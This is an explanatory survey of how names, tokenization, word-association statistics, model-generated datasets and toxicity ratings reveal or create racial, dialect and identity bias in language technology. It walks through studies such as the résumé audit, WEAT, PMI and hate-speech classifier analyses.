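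Black and White Americans share many surnames, partly because slaveholders gave names to the people they enslaved. Distinctively Black first names became more popular after the 1960s, around the time of the Black Power movement, and experiments on race usually use them. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) required White and Asian surnames for which at least 90% of bearers were of that race, but accepted Black surnames at 45%.

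A threshold can also remove a whole group. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), a study of language models, kept only first names that appeared at least 200 times in the voter data and belonged mostly to people of one racial group. This left 5,748 names, but only one for people outside the four largest groups, so the study dropped that category, which included Native Americans.

### The résumé experiment and the class objection

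Most name-swapping tests of language models follow the design of *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Researchers in Britain had used similar methods since about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half African American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington.

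The researchers chose first names from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974–79, taking those that were most common in one racial group relative to the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people didn't recognise them as Black names, so the researchers left them out.

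In one hiring experiment, applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with Black names had to send about 15. A White name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience. Because the researchers assigned names at random, the names must have caused the gap. It is harder to establish what employers inferred from the names, since they may also take a name like Lakisha as a sign of a poorer background.

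In reply to this objection, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the average education of mothers who had chosen each name and found little relationship with callbacks. They also varied the applicants' addresses. A wealthier neighbourhood raised the callback rate, but it helped Black applicants no more than White ones. If employers mainly feared that Black applicants were poor, one might have expected it to help Black applicants more. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested the objection with a larger set of names and detailed public records, and also defended the method.

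However, employers act on what they believe about a name, which may differ from what birth certificates show. Crabtree and colleagues asked 11,530 Americans about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and income than people with White or Asian names. In one of the five surveys, the researchers also stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, though the gap was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university.

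These surveys show that names suggest class, but they do not establish that employers rejected applicants because of it. The résumé experiment is still strong evidence that a Black-sounding name reduces an applicant's chance of a callback, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that reduction would remain if employers had no impression of the applicant's class.

How researchers choose names can make this confounding worse. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if it is popular with highly educated Black mothers (e.g. Jalen, Nia) than if it is popular with less educated Black mothers (e.g. DaShawn, Tanisha). Keeping only names that people readily recognise as Black may therefore tilt a sample towards poorer families.

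Age is another confounder, as Johfre (2020) points out in *What Age Is in a Name?*. The babies in Bertrand and Mullainathan's records are now about 50 years old, so an auditor who compares their names with names from a recent list may be comparing generations as well as races. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics, which can help researchers choose better-matched names.

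### How rare names end up in pieces

How often a name occurs also affects how a language model represents it. Many tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until it reaches a set number of tokens. A name that occurs often enough in the sample becomes a single token. Rarer names stay in pieces, so a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

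A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adjusts it during training. The embedding for "Emily" reflects the passages in which that name appeared. For "Emilee", the model has to combine two tokens that also occur in other words, and the training data contains fewer examples of the combination. Both disadvantages result from the name's rarity, so they are hard to study separately.

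An and Rudinger counted how often 608 names appear in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the text used to train BERT, an early language model. Names kept as a single token were more frequent on average than names split into several. Tokenizers also keep short names whole more often, and Asian first names in their data averaged 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic first names.

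### An early attempt to separate race from token length

An and Rudinger then tested whether race and token length each affect a model's behaviour. They trained three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Changing a person's name in these questions shouldn't change the answer.

For BERT, they selected 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. They put the names into millions of questions with automatically written wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a given word. For instance, when the question was about Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. They calculated this error rate for each name across 736 words.

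To compare two groups of names, the researchers averaged three profiles from each group and checked which of the two averages each profile was closer to. If the groups made no difference, this method would identify a name's group about half the time. With BERT, it was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It distinguished single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, and also from three-token Black women's names. The results for the other two models were weaker.

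Race and token length were each associated with differences in behaviour, even with the other held constant. But the test detects any difference, harmful or not. An and Rudinger also didn't match the names on frequency, so the apparent effect of token length could partly be an effect of rarity.

They tried to remove the differences by balancing the names in the question-answering data, but this had little effect. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from pretraining, which is plausible, but they did not test this by changing the pretraining data.

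### Half a million names in 12 tokenizers

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied newer models and many more names. They collected 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's 2022 voter register, and ran them through the tokenizers of 12 models, including GPT-5, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some models share a tokenizer, so the 12 produced only eight distinct patterns of results.

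Fewer than 5% of the names (23,095) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Even these counts are generous, because Nayeem and Rafiei tried eight versions of each name, varying the capitalisation and whether there was a space in front. GPT-5's tokenizer has 13,575 single-token names by this method, but only 6,769 when the name is capitalised and follows a space, as it usually does in a sentence. Some of the others may be single tokens because they are also ordinary words, such as "mark" or "grace". This problem is probably greater in Arabic, where many names are also everyday words.

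To compare groups, the researchers kept 7,469 names that had at least 100 bearers and were at least 70% associated with one race and one gender. The table shows the share of these names that were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

| Group associated with the name | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
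| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

With both genders combined, the share was 47.2% for White-associated names and 17.6% for Black-associated names. It was also higher for White-associated names in every tokenizer.

Nayeem and Rafiei then estimated how much of this gap remains between names of similar frequency and length. They expressed the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio for Black-associated compared with White-associated names is:

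(0.176 / 0.824) / (0.472 / 0.528) ≈ 0.24

Adjusted for frequency, length and gender, the odds ratio was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.50). At that ratio, if a White-associated name had a 50% chance of being a single token, a Black-associated name of the same gender, length and frequency would have about a 30% chance.

The adjustment bases a name's frequency on the number of people in the records who have it, but tokenizers learn from text. If journalists and other writers mention people with Black-associated names less often, those names will be rarer in text than in the voter register. That could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

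The results for Asian-associated names also suggest that voter counts are a poor guide to how often names appear in text. After adjustment, their odds of being a single token were 1.55 times those of White-associated names, perhaps because many of them are rare in Florida but common in text from other countries. Counting the names in the text used to build each tokenizer would help test this.

### The 200 matched pairs

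To see whether these differences carry over into a model's internal processing, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of race and gender in the table above. One name in each pair was a single token in three models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B. The other took two or three tokens in all of them. Within each group, the researchers chose the pairs with the lowest values of this score:

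|difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

A one-letter difference in length therefore counts as much as one name being 28% more common than the other. The shares are the proportions of people with a name who belong to its main racial group and gender.

The researchers put each name into four kinds of prompt, about a fellowship, a job, a patient and a loan. Everything except the name stayed the same, and each prompt ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. They took these probabilities from a layer partway through the network, before the model had produced its final output, and combined them into a score:

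S(name) = sum over adjectives of P(adjective | name) × weight(adjective)

For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for one name. Its score is 1.50 + 0.47 − 0.63 = 1.34. If the probabilities for another name are 25%, 50% and 25%, its score is 0.94, and the gap is 0.40. For the patient, the signs are reversed, so "worried" raises the score and "healthy" lowers it. The weights come from an existing dictionary of word sentiment and are sometimes odd. "Outstanding" has a weight of only 2.03, less than half that of "excellent".

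Nayeem and Rafiei used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half to measure the gaps. A positive gap means the single-token name scored higher.

| Model | Fellowship | Job | Patient | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |

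All four averages are positive, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each. In a wider test with eight models, 23 of the 32 gaps were positive, so the pattern appears in more than one model but is far from universal.

The researchers also applied the same score to the models' final predictions, where the average gap was close to zero for the fellowship and had reversed for the job and the patient. Only the loan gap still favoured single-token names. The study therefore doesn't show that people with split names get worse decisions.

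Nayeem and Rafiei couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the training text or what the text said about people with that name, so they don't claim that tokenization alone causes the gaps. A name that many famous people share may become a single token and also pick up favourable associations. Both would then come from the corpus, and the token might have no effect of its own. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same text, with tokenizers that differ only in which names they keep whole.

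In another experiment, the researchers altered a model's internal representations of two names, moving one towards words like "competent" and the other away from them. The model's choice between candidates with those names then usually shifted in the expected direction. This shows that such associations can affect decisions, but not that splitting a name creates them.

Some evidence also counts against a large effect. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models choose between two names to complete a sentence, 300,000 times in all. The names that models chose more often had about as many tokens as the others. But all the names came from lists of the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s, so the test provides little evidence about rare names.

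### Choosing names for an audit

The cause of these results isn't settled, but they complicate audits that swap names. An auditor may match two names for class and age and still give the model two different kinds of input. Two names can also match for one model but not for another, because tokenizers differ. BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy".

Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking every name with the tested model's tokenizer. Auditors can then balance the number of single-token names across groups, or report results for single-token and split names separately.

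However, only 12% of the common Black women's names in the study were a single token in any of the tokenizers. An audit balanced by using only those names would leave out the other 88%, whose bearers may fare worse. If tokenizers split these names because the corpus rarely mentions the people who have them, balancing would also hide part of the disparity the auditor wants to measure.

Matched names are better for finding out why a model treats two people differently, but to estimate how it treats a whole group, an auditor needs names typical of that group, including those the tokenizer splits. An and Rudinger note that unequal treatment would still be unfair if tokenization were its main cause, although that finding might suggest a technical remedy.

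## How do the words around identity terms reveal skewed descriptions?

Researchers can count the words near an identity term such as "Muslim" or "Dalit" and check whether any appear more often than chance would predict. These counts reveal lopsided descriptions, but they are unreliable for rare words. A lopsided count can also come from ordinary news coverage, a second meaning of the term, or a text that attacks the stereotype.

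### Measuring association with PMI

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same sentence or within a distance the researcher chooses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses a window of 5 tokens, while *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which compares associations in a corpus with bias in models, counts words up to 40 places away on either side. A wider window finds more pairs, including more accidental ones.

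Raw counts mostly show which words are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words co-occur with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, w) = log₂ [ P(a, w) / (P(a) × P(w)) ]

P(a) is the share of sentences that contain the identity term, P(w) the share that contain the other word, and P(a, w) the share that contain both. In a corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, an identity term might appear in 1,000 and a trait word such as "violent" in 2,000. If the two were unrelated, about 2 sentences would contain both (1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000). If 20 do, the pair is ten times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is log₂(10) = 3.32.

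PMI has no fixed upper limit, so researchers often use a normalised version:

nPMI(a, w) = PMI(a, w) / −log₂ P(a, w)

This runs from −1 for words that never co-occur, through 0 for unrelated words, to 1 for words that only appear together. In the example it is 3.32 / 15.61, or about 0.21.

When pointwise mutual information (PMI) is used to measure how strongly a word is associated with different groups, it is safer to compare the groups' scores with each other than with zero. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) assumes that in an unbiased world, a word like "honourable" would have a PMI of about 0 with every gender and race. But "honourable" and identity terms are both used mostly to describe people, which raises their PMI. If only half the sentences in a corpus are about people, and both kinds of word appear only in those, every group will have a PMI of about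 1 with "honourable" even if writers treat all groups alike.

### How three sentences can look like twenty

The next table keeps the identity term at 1,000 sentences and varies the other numbers.

| Sentences with the trait word | Expected with both | Found with both | PMI | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 3.32 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.91 | 0.21 |
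| 200 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.32 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

The rarer trait word gets the same PMI from two sentences as the common one got from twenty, and the same nPMI from three. A single writer could produce all three. Among 1,000 equally rare words with no real link to the group, about 18 would still appear with it at least twice by chance, and about one would appear with it three times. Those words will be near the top of the list if a researcher ranks the whole vocabulary by PMI.

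The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes two ways to lower the inflated scores of rare words. One adds a small constant to every count, and the other adjusts the formula to treat rare words as more common than they are. Many studies also ignore pairs below a minimum count. Negative scores are even less reliable. A pair expected to appear twice by chance will be absent about 14% of the time, so its absence means little. Researchers often set all negative scores to zero for this reason, but that also hides cases where writers use words of praise for a group less often than chance would predict.

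Comparing two groups removes one source of trouble. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract one group's PMI from the other's. The overall frequency of the trait word then cancels out, leaving the logarithm of a simple ratio:

PMI(A, w) − PMI(B, w) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

On the English Wikipedia, for example, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near words like "she" and "woman" as near words like "he" and "man". The standard error of the natural logarithm of this ratio is roughly √(1/f_A + 1/f_B), where f_A and f_B are the two joint counts. The table applies this formula to two groups that a corpus mentions equally often.

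| Joint counts | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.18 to 22 |
| 20 and 10 | 2 | 0.94 to 4.3 |
| 200 and 100 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

Even a difference of 20 co-occurrences against 10 could be due to chance. The formula also understates the uncertainty because it treats every co-occurrence as independent, when one article may repeat a phrase a dozen times and other sites may copy the article. Removing duplicates and counting documents instead of sentences would help.

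### From counts to word vectors

Counting how often words appear together misses associations between words that rarely do. "Lakisha" and "pleasant" may never share a sentence, but the words that appear around each can be compared. Word embeddings, also called vectors, make this comparison possible because they represent words used in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers.

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair, say, certain names with pleasant or unpleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a name w, a set of pleasant words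 A and a set of unpleasant words B, the formula is:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares two sets of names, X and Y:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

If White names averaged 0.10 on s and Black names −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.085, the effect size d would be 0.12 / 0.085, or about 1.41.

Caliskan and colleagues found this value, though the averages here are invented. They used vectors other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, with 32 names for each group and 25 words of each kind. The largest possible d is 2, and shuffling the names at random would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 million tries. They replicated every human bias they tested, including the harmless preference for flowers over insects.

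*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, includes the full word lists. The unpleasant words include "jail", "poverty" and "murder", so Black names could score badly because of news reports about crime and inequality, even if no writer expressed dislike. But the researchers also tested 16 names per group from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with a shorter list of words like "nasty", "awful" and "failure". The effect size was still 1.28, compared with 1.50 for the longer list, so "jail", "poverty" and "murder" can't explain the whole result.

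WEAT has other limits. The effect size d is relative, so it would be the same even if both sets of names were closer to pleasant words, one more so than the other. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes replacing the single effect size with a test that has several levels. Because d also divides by the spread between names, a tiny gap can give a large value. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and shows that a convenient choice of attribute words can make almost any word look gendered compared with another. Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from published psychology studies instead of choosing the words themselves. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that software using the embeddings is biased. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that bias measured in embeddings does not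 correlate with bias in the applications that use them.

The biggest problem with the names result is that Black names are rarer. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some Black names that hardly appeared in the corpus, along with the same number of White names chosen at random, but this doesn't make the remaining names equally common. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place frequent words near each other. A rare name may therefore end up near unpleasant words regardless of what is written about people who have it.

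*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Areas with more anti-Black WEAT scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of 0.23. When the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the correlation fell to 0.06, and none of the five measures of racial hostility remained significantly linked to WEAT scores.

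They call the original link "a complete methodological artifact", which is a little strong. With 214 areas, a weak relationship could easily fail to reach significance, and a study of regional differences can't measure how much of the 1.41 comes from rarity. Still, anyone who reports a WEAT score for names should first match the names on frequency.

Embeddings may offer little advantage over PMI when words are common enough for their co-occurrences to be counted. Valentini and colleagues compared PMI with two kinds of embedding by checking how well each tracked the share of women in US occupations. The correlations were 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both embeddings. With PMI, a researcher can also look up the sentences behind a score.

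### Facts, exceptions and bad news

A skewed count may reflect the world. In the web text that Caliskan and colleagues used, the strength of 50 occupations' association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs. Official statistics can show whether a skew matches the world, but even an accurate average can cause harm if it leads a model to treat a particular engineer as a man.

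Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume. They write "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", so the word "male" may be strongly associated with nursing even though most nurses are women. Researchers call this reporting bias. If it dominated descriptions of gender and work, the correlation of 0.90 would have been much weaker or negative. But English writers can hardly avoid "he" and "she", whereas they choose whether to mention that someone is Muslim or Black. The gender result is therefore little evidence that reporting bias is weak for other identity terms. To test for it, researchers need texts about people whose group they know from another source. They could then see whether, for instance, a newspaper gives a suspect's religion more often when the suspect is Muslim.

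News causes a related problem because it covers conflict. In the earlier example, the identity term appears in 1,000 sentences and the trait word in 2,000. If news makes up a tenth of the corpus but contains 900 of the first and 1,900 of the second, the expected number of news sentences with both by chance is 900 × 1,900 / 100,000 = 17.1. If all 20 sentences with both are in the news, the PMI within the news is only log₂(20 / 17.1) = 0.23, down from 3.32.

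Splitting the corpus by source would explain nearly all of this association. The association could still do harm, because a model trained on the whole corpus learns from text that mentions the group mainly in stories about violence. A developer would learn from the split that the mix of sources matters more here than the wording of individual articles. The next step would be to compare the group with others in the same newspapers.

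### Quotation, second meanings and who is writing

PMI treats a column arguing that Muslims aren't violent the same as one claiming that they are. The only good check is to read the sentences and sort them by whether they assert the stereotype, report someone else's view or reject it. A researcher can read all of them if there are 20, or read a random sample of 100 if there are thousands, which is enough to estimate each category's share to within about ten percentage points.

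Readers need clear definitions to judge whether a description is skewed. In a study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers who judged texts in African American English agreed no better than chance on which ones reinforced stereotypes. Highlighting the relevant words may help with simpler judgements. In *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), people who found and classified identity terms in 337 online comments agreed much more often when software had already marked likely terms, although some of that agreement may come from their accepting the software's suggestions.

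An identity term with several meanings can create an association or hide one. If 400 of the 1,000 sentences with "black" are about cars and shoes, and none of them contain the trait word, only 1.2 sentences about people would be expected to contain both words by chance, and leaving out the 400 raises the PMI from 3.32 to 4.06. If the trait word is "shiny", however, the whole association may come from sentences about shoes.

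Software that filters out the unwanted meanings of identity terms can also discard real mentions. Klu and Sethi built a list of about 15,000 identity terms and tested several ways of finding them in comments that people had labelled. Matching the words alone gave an F1 score of 91.1%. Filters that checked whether the term described a person missed more real mentions and scored lower. Such a filter can discard "Black churches" along with "black cars". The best method, a model trained for the task, reached only 91.9%. Ambiguity may matter more in general web text than in comments, where people often argue about social groups.

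It also matters whether group members wrote the descriptions. Researchers can separate phrases like "I am a Muslim" from other mentions, or use pages on which people introduce themselves, such as those Lucy and colleagues collected. If "violent" is common only in other people's writing, the skew comes from how outsiders portray the group. If it is also common in members' own writing, they may be discussing violence against them, which researchers can confirm only by reading the passages. People who state their identity online aren't typical of their group, though, and a Muslim journalist who writes about Muslims in the third person will be counted as an outsider.

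These checks find only stereotypes that someone thought to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert based in the United States may not think to test Indian surnames for caste bias, and it proposes an automatic search. Bhatt and colleagues instead compiled stereotypes about Indian groups. Lists of insults also miss flattering associations. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* found "European" paired with "kind" in one dataset, which disadvantages other groups if writers seldom call them kind.

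### The same stereotypes in model-written text

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, so a skewed description can pass from an old corpus into a new one. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested this with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators had shown paid workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false.

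Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions and a third of the original training captions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. Each model wrote a dataset with 133,629 training pairs. The new sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, so the models hadn't just copied the original. The researchers then ranked words by PMI with "man", "woman" and similar terms, ignoring pairs that appeared fewer than three times and words already in the caption.

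The human workers' top words for "woman" included "mascara", "lipstick" and "knitting". GPT-4's included "oven", "baking", "bikini" and "heels", and Mistral's included "sewing" and "baby". For "man" or "men", the models favoured words like "mowing", "golf", "boxing" and "football".

A minimum of three is low enough to admit words that aren't statistically significant. In the human dataset, none of the ten top words for "man", which include "nose" and "popcorn", passed the researchers' significance test, compared with six of GPT-4's. This difference may reflect repetition rather than greater prejudice in GPT-4. Models tend to repeat phrases, which makes it easier for words to reach significance, and GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

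Some of the stereotypes may also come from the original photos. If the captions place women in kitchens more often than they place men there, a model may mention an oven because the caption describes a kitchen, even if the word "oven" isn't in it. Swapping "man" and "woman" in each caption would separate the captions' influence from the model's own associations, but Proebsting and Poliak didn't do this. They do show that the finished datasets contain the stereotypes, whatever their source, and that anyone who trains on the unfiltered data will pass them on.

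The false captions show why the purpose of a text matters. When the original caption mentioned women, Llama's false versions favoured "football" and GPT-4's favoured "business" and "suits". A count that ignored the labels would make these words look like progress, but the models may have produced them because they seemed unlikely for women.

The method found almost nothing for race. The top words for most racial and ethnic terms were "is", "the" and "a". The models also mentioned race much less often than the human workers did, so there was little text to count. The lack of findings may therefore reflect how rarely the models mentioned race rather than an absence of racial stereotypes.

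## How do human and machine ratings penalise dialect and identity terms?

Developers use ratings of text to teach toxicity classifiers which comments to flag and chatbots which answers to give. If raters mark harmless African American English (AAE) as offensive, software trained on their ratings will probably do the same. A classifier can also learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse when the term appears mostly in abusive examples, even if every rating is correct. The evidence for both problems is strong in toxicity classifiers, but more mixed in the ratings used to tune chatbots. Language models used as raters rate AAE much more harshly than the standard variety, but names change their ratings only slightly.

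### How correct labels can mislead a classifier

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 comments are marked as toxic, and "gay" appears in 300 of the toxic comments and 200 of the harmless ones. Then 60% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier that relies on single words would give "I am a gay man" a 60% chance of being toxic if the other words were neutral. Adding 2,500 harmless comments that contain "gay" would lower this to 10% (300 of 3,000).

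The example uses real proportions from a study of 127,820 comments on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of this table gives an estimate of how many comments with each term were toxic, assuming that 10% of all comments were (the share in the paper's test set was 9.6%).

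| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 60% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 50% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 40% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 25% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 20% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 7% |

The rarer terms gave the classifier little to learn from. "Queer", for instance, appeared in fewer than 80 comments.

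The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. To test the result, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated:

Total gap = sum over terms of |false-positive rate for the term − overall false-positive rate|

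The total gap across the 51 terms fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help (77.72). The total for one classifier can't exceed 51, so these figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

This remedy took little effort, but it covered only the terms on the researchers' list and left most of the gap in place. The templates are also much simpler than real comments. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), used real comments labelled for the identities they mention. The problem affected more than one classifier. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues,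 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless.

### AAE tweets in hate-speech datasets

Dialect can mislead a classifier even when a text contains no identity term. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The researchers scored the tweets for African American English (AAE) with the 2016 classifier by Blodgett and colleagues. Tweets with higher AAE scores were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

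They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on tweets it hadn't seen.

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

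The classifiers rated AAE too harshly and white-aligned English too leniently. But the 46.3% error rate overstates how often they flagged harmless tweets. The smaller collection has a separate label for hate speech, so the rate also counts hateful tweets that the classifier labelled merely offensive.

These comparisons depend on a dialect classifier that works mainly by vocabulary, and it may pick out tweets containing the same words that raters dislike. Sap and colleagues therefore also used tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave African Americans' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white people's tweets. When the researchers sorted a different set of tweets by dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is smaller for stated race, as expected if many African Americans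 tweet in the standard variety. Treating either gap as bias still requires assuming, as the researchers state, that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

They also tested whether knowing more about the writer changed the ratings. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One set of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

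| What raters saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment shows that ratings of AAE depend partly on what raters know about the writer, but it doesn't show that the new ratings were more accurate. The sample included tweets that earlier raters had found abusive, and some workers may have said "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white, so asking AAE speakers to rate the same tweets would have been a better standard.

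### Raters, keywords and later tests

The way tweets are collected also contributes to the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. All five classifiers flagged tweets by users with high AAE scores more often for at least one kind of abuse. The creators of these collections had searched Twitter for words they associated with hate. Some of those words are common in everyday AAE, so the searches brought in many AAE tweets.

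To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a reclaimed racial slur, one classifier labelled 57.8% of the AAE-aligned tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. The gap grew in one case. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

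One classifier labelled 17.3% of all AAE-aligned tweets "offensive" and 6.5% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The slur appears in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Multiplying these shares by how often the classifier flagged tweets with each word shows that such tweets account for about 2 points of the gap. The other 9 or so come from tweets with neither word, which may contain harmless dialect, other swearing or real abuse. The study had no independent labels for abuse, so its data can't distinguish between these.

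A classifier trained on labels from expert raters, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, still flagged 2.3% of AAE-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones.

Ratings also vary with the raters' own views. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE, and a separate group of 173 rated 571 posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate AAE as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. These are correlations, but they mean a company's labels depend partly on which raters it hires.

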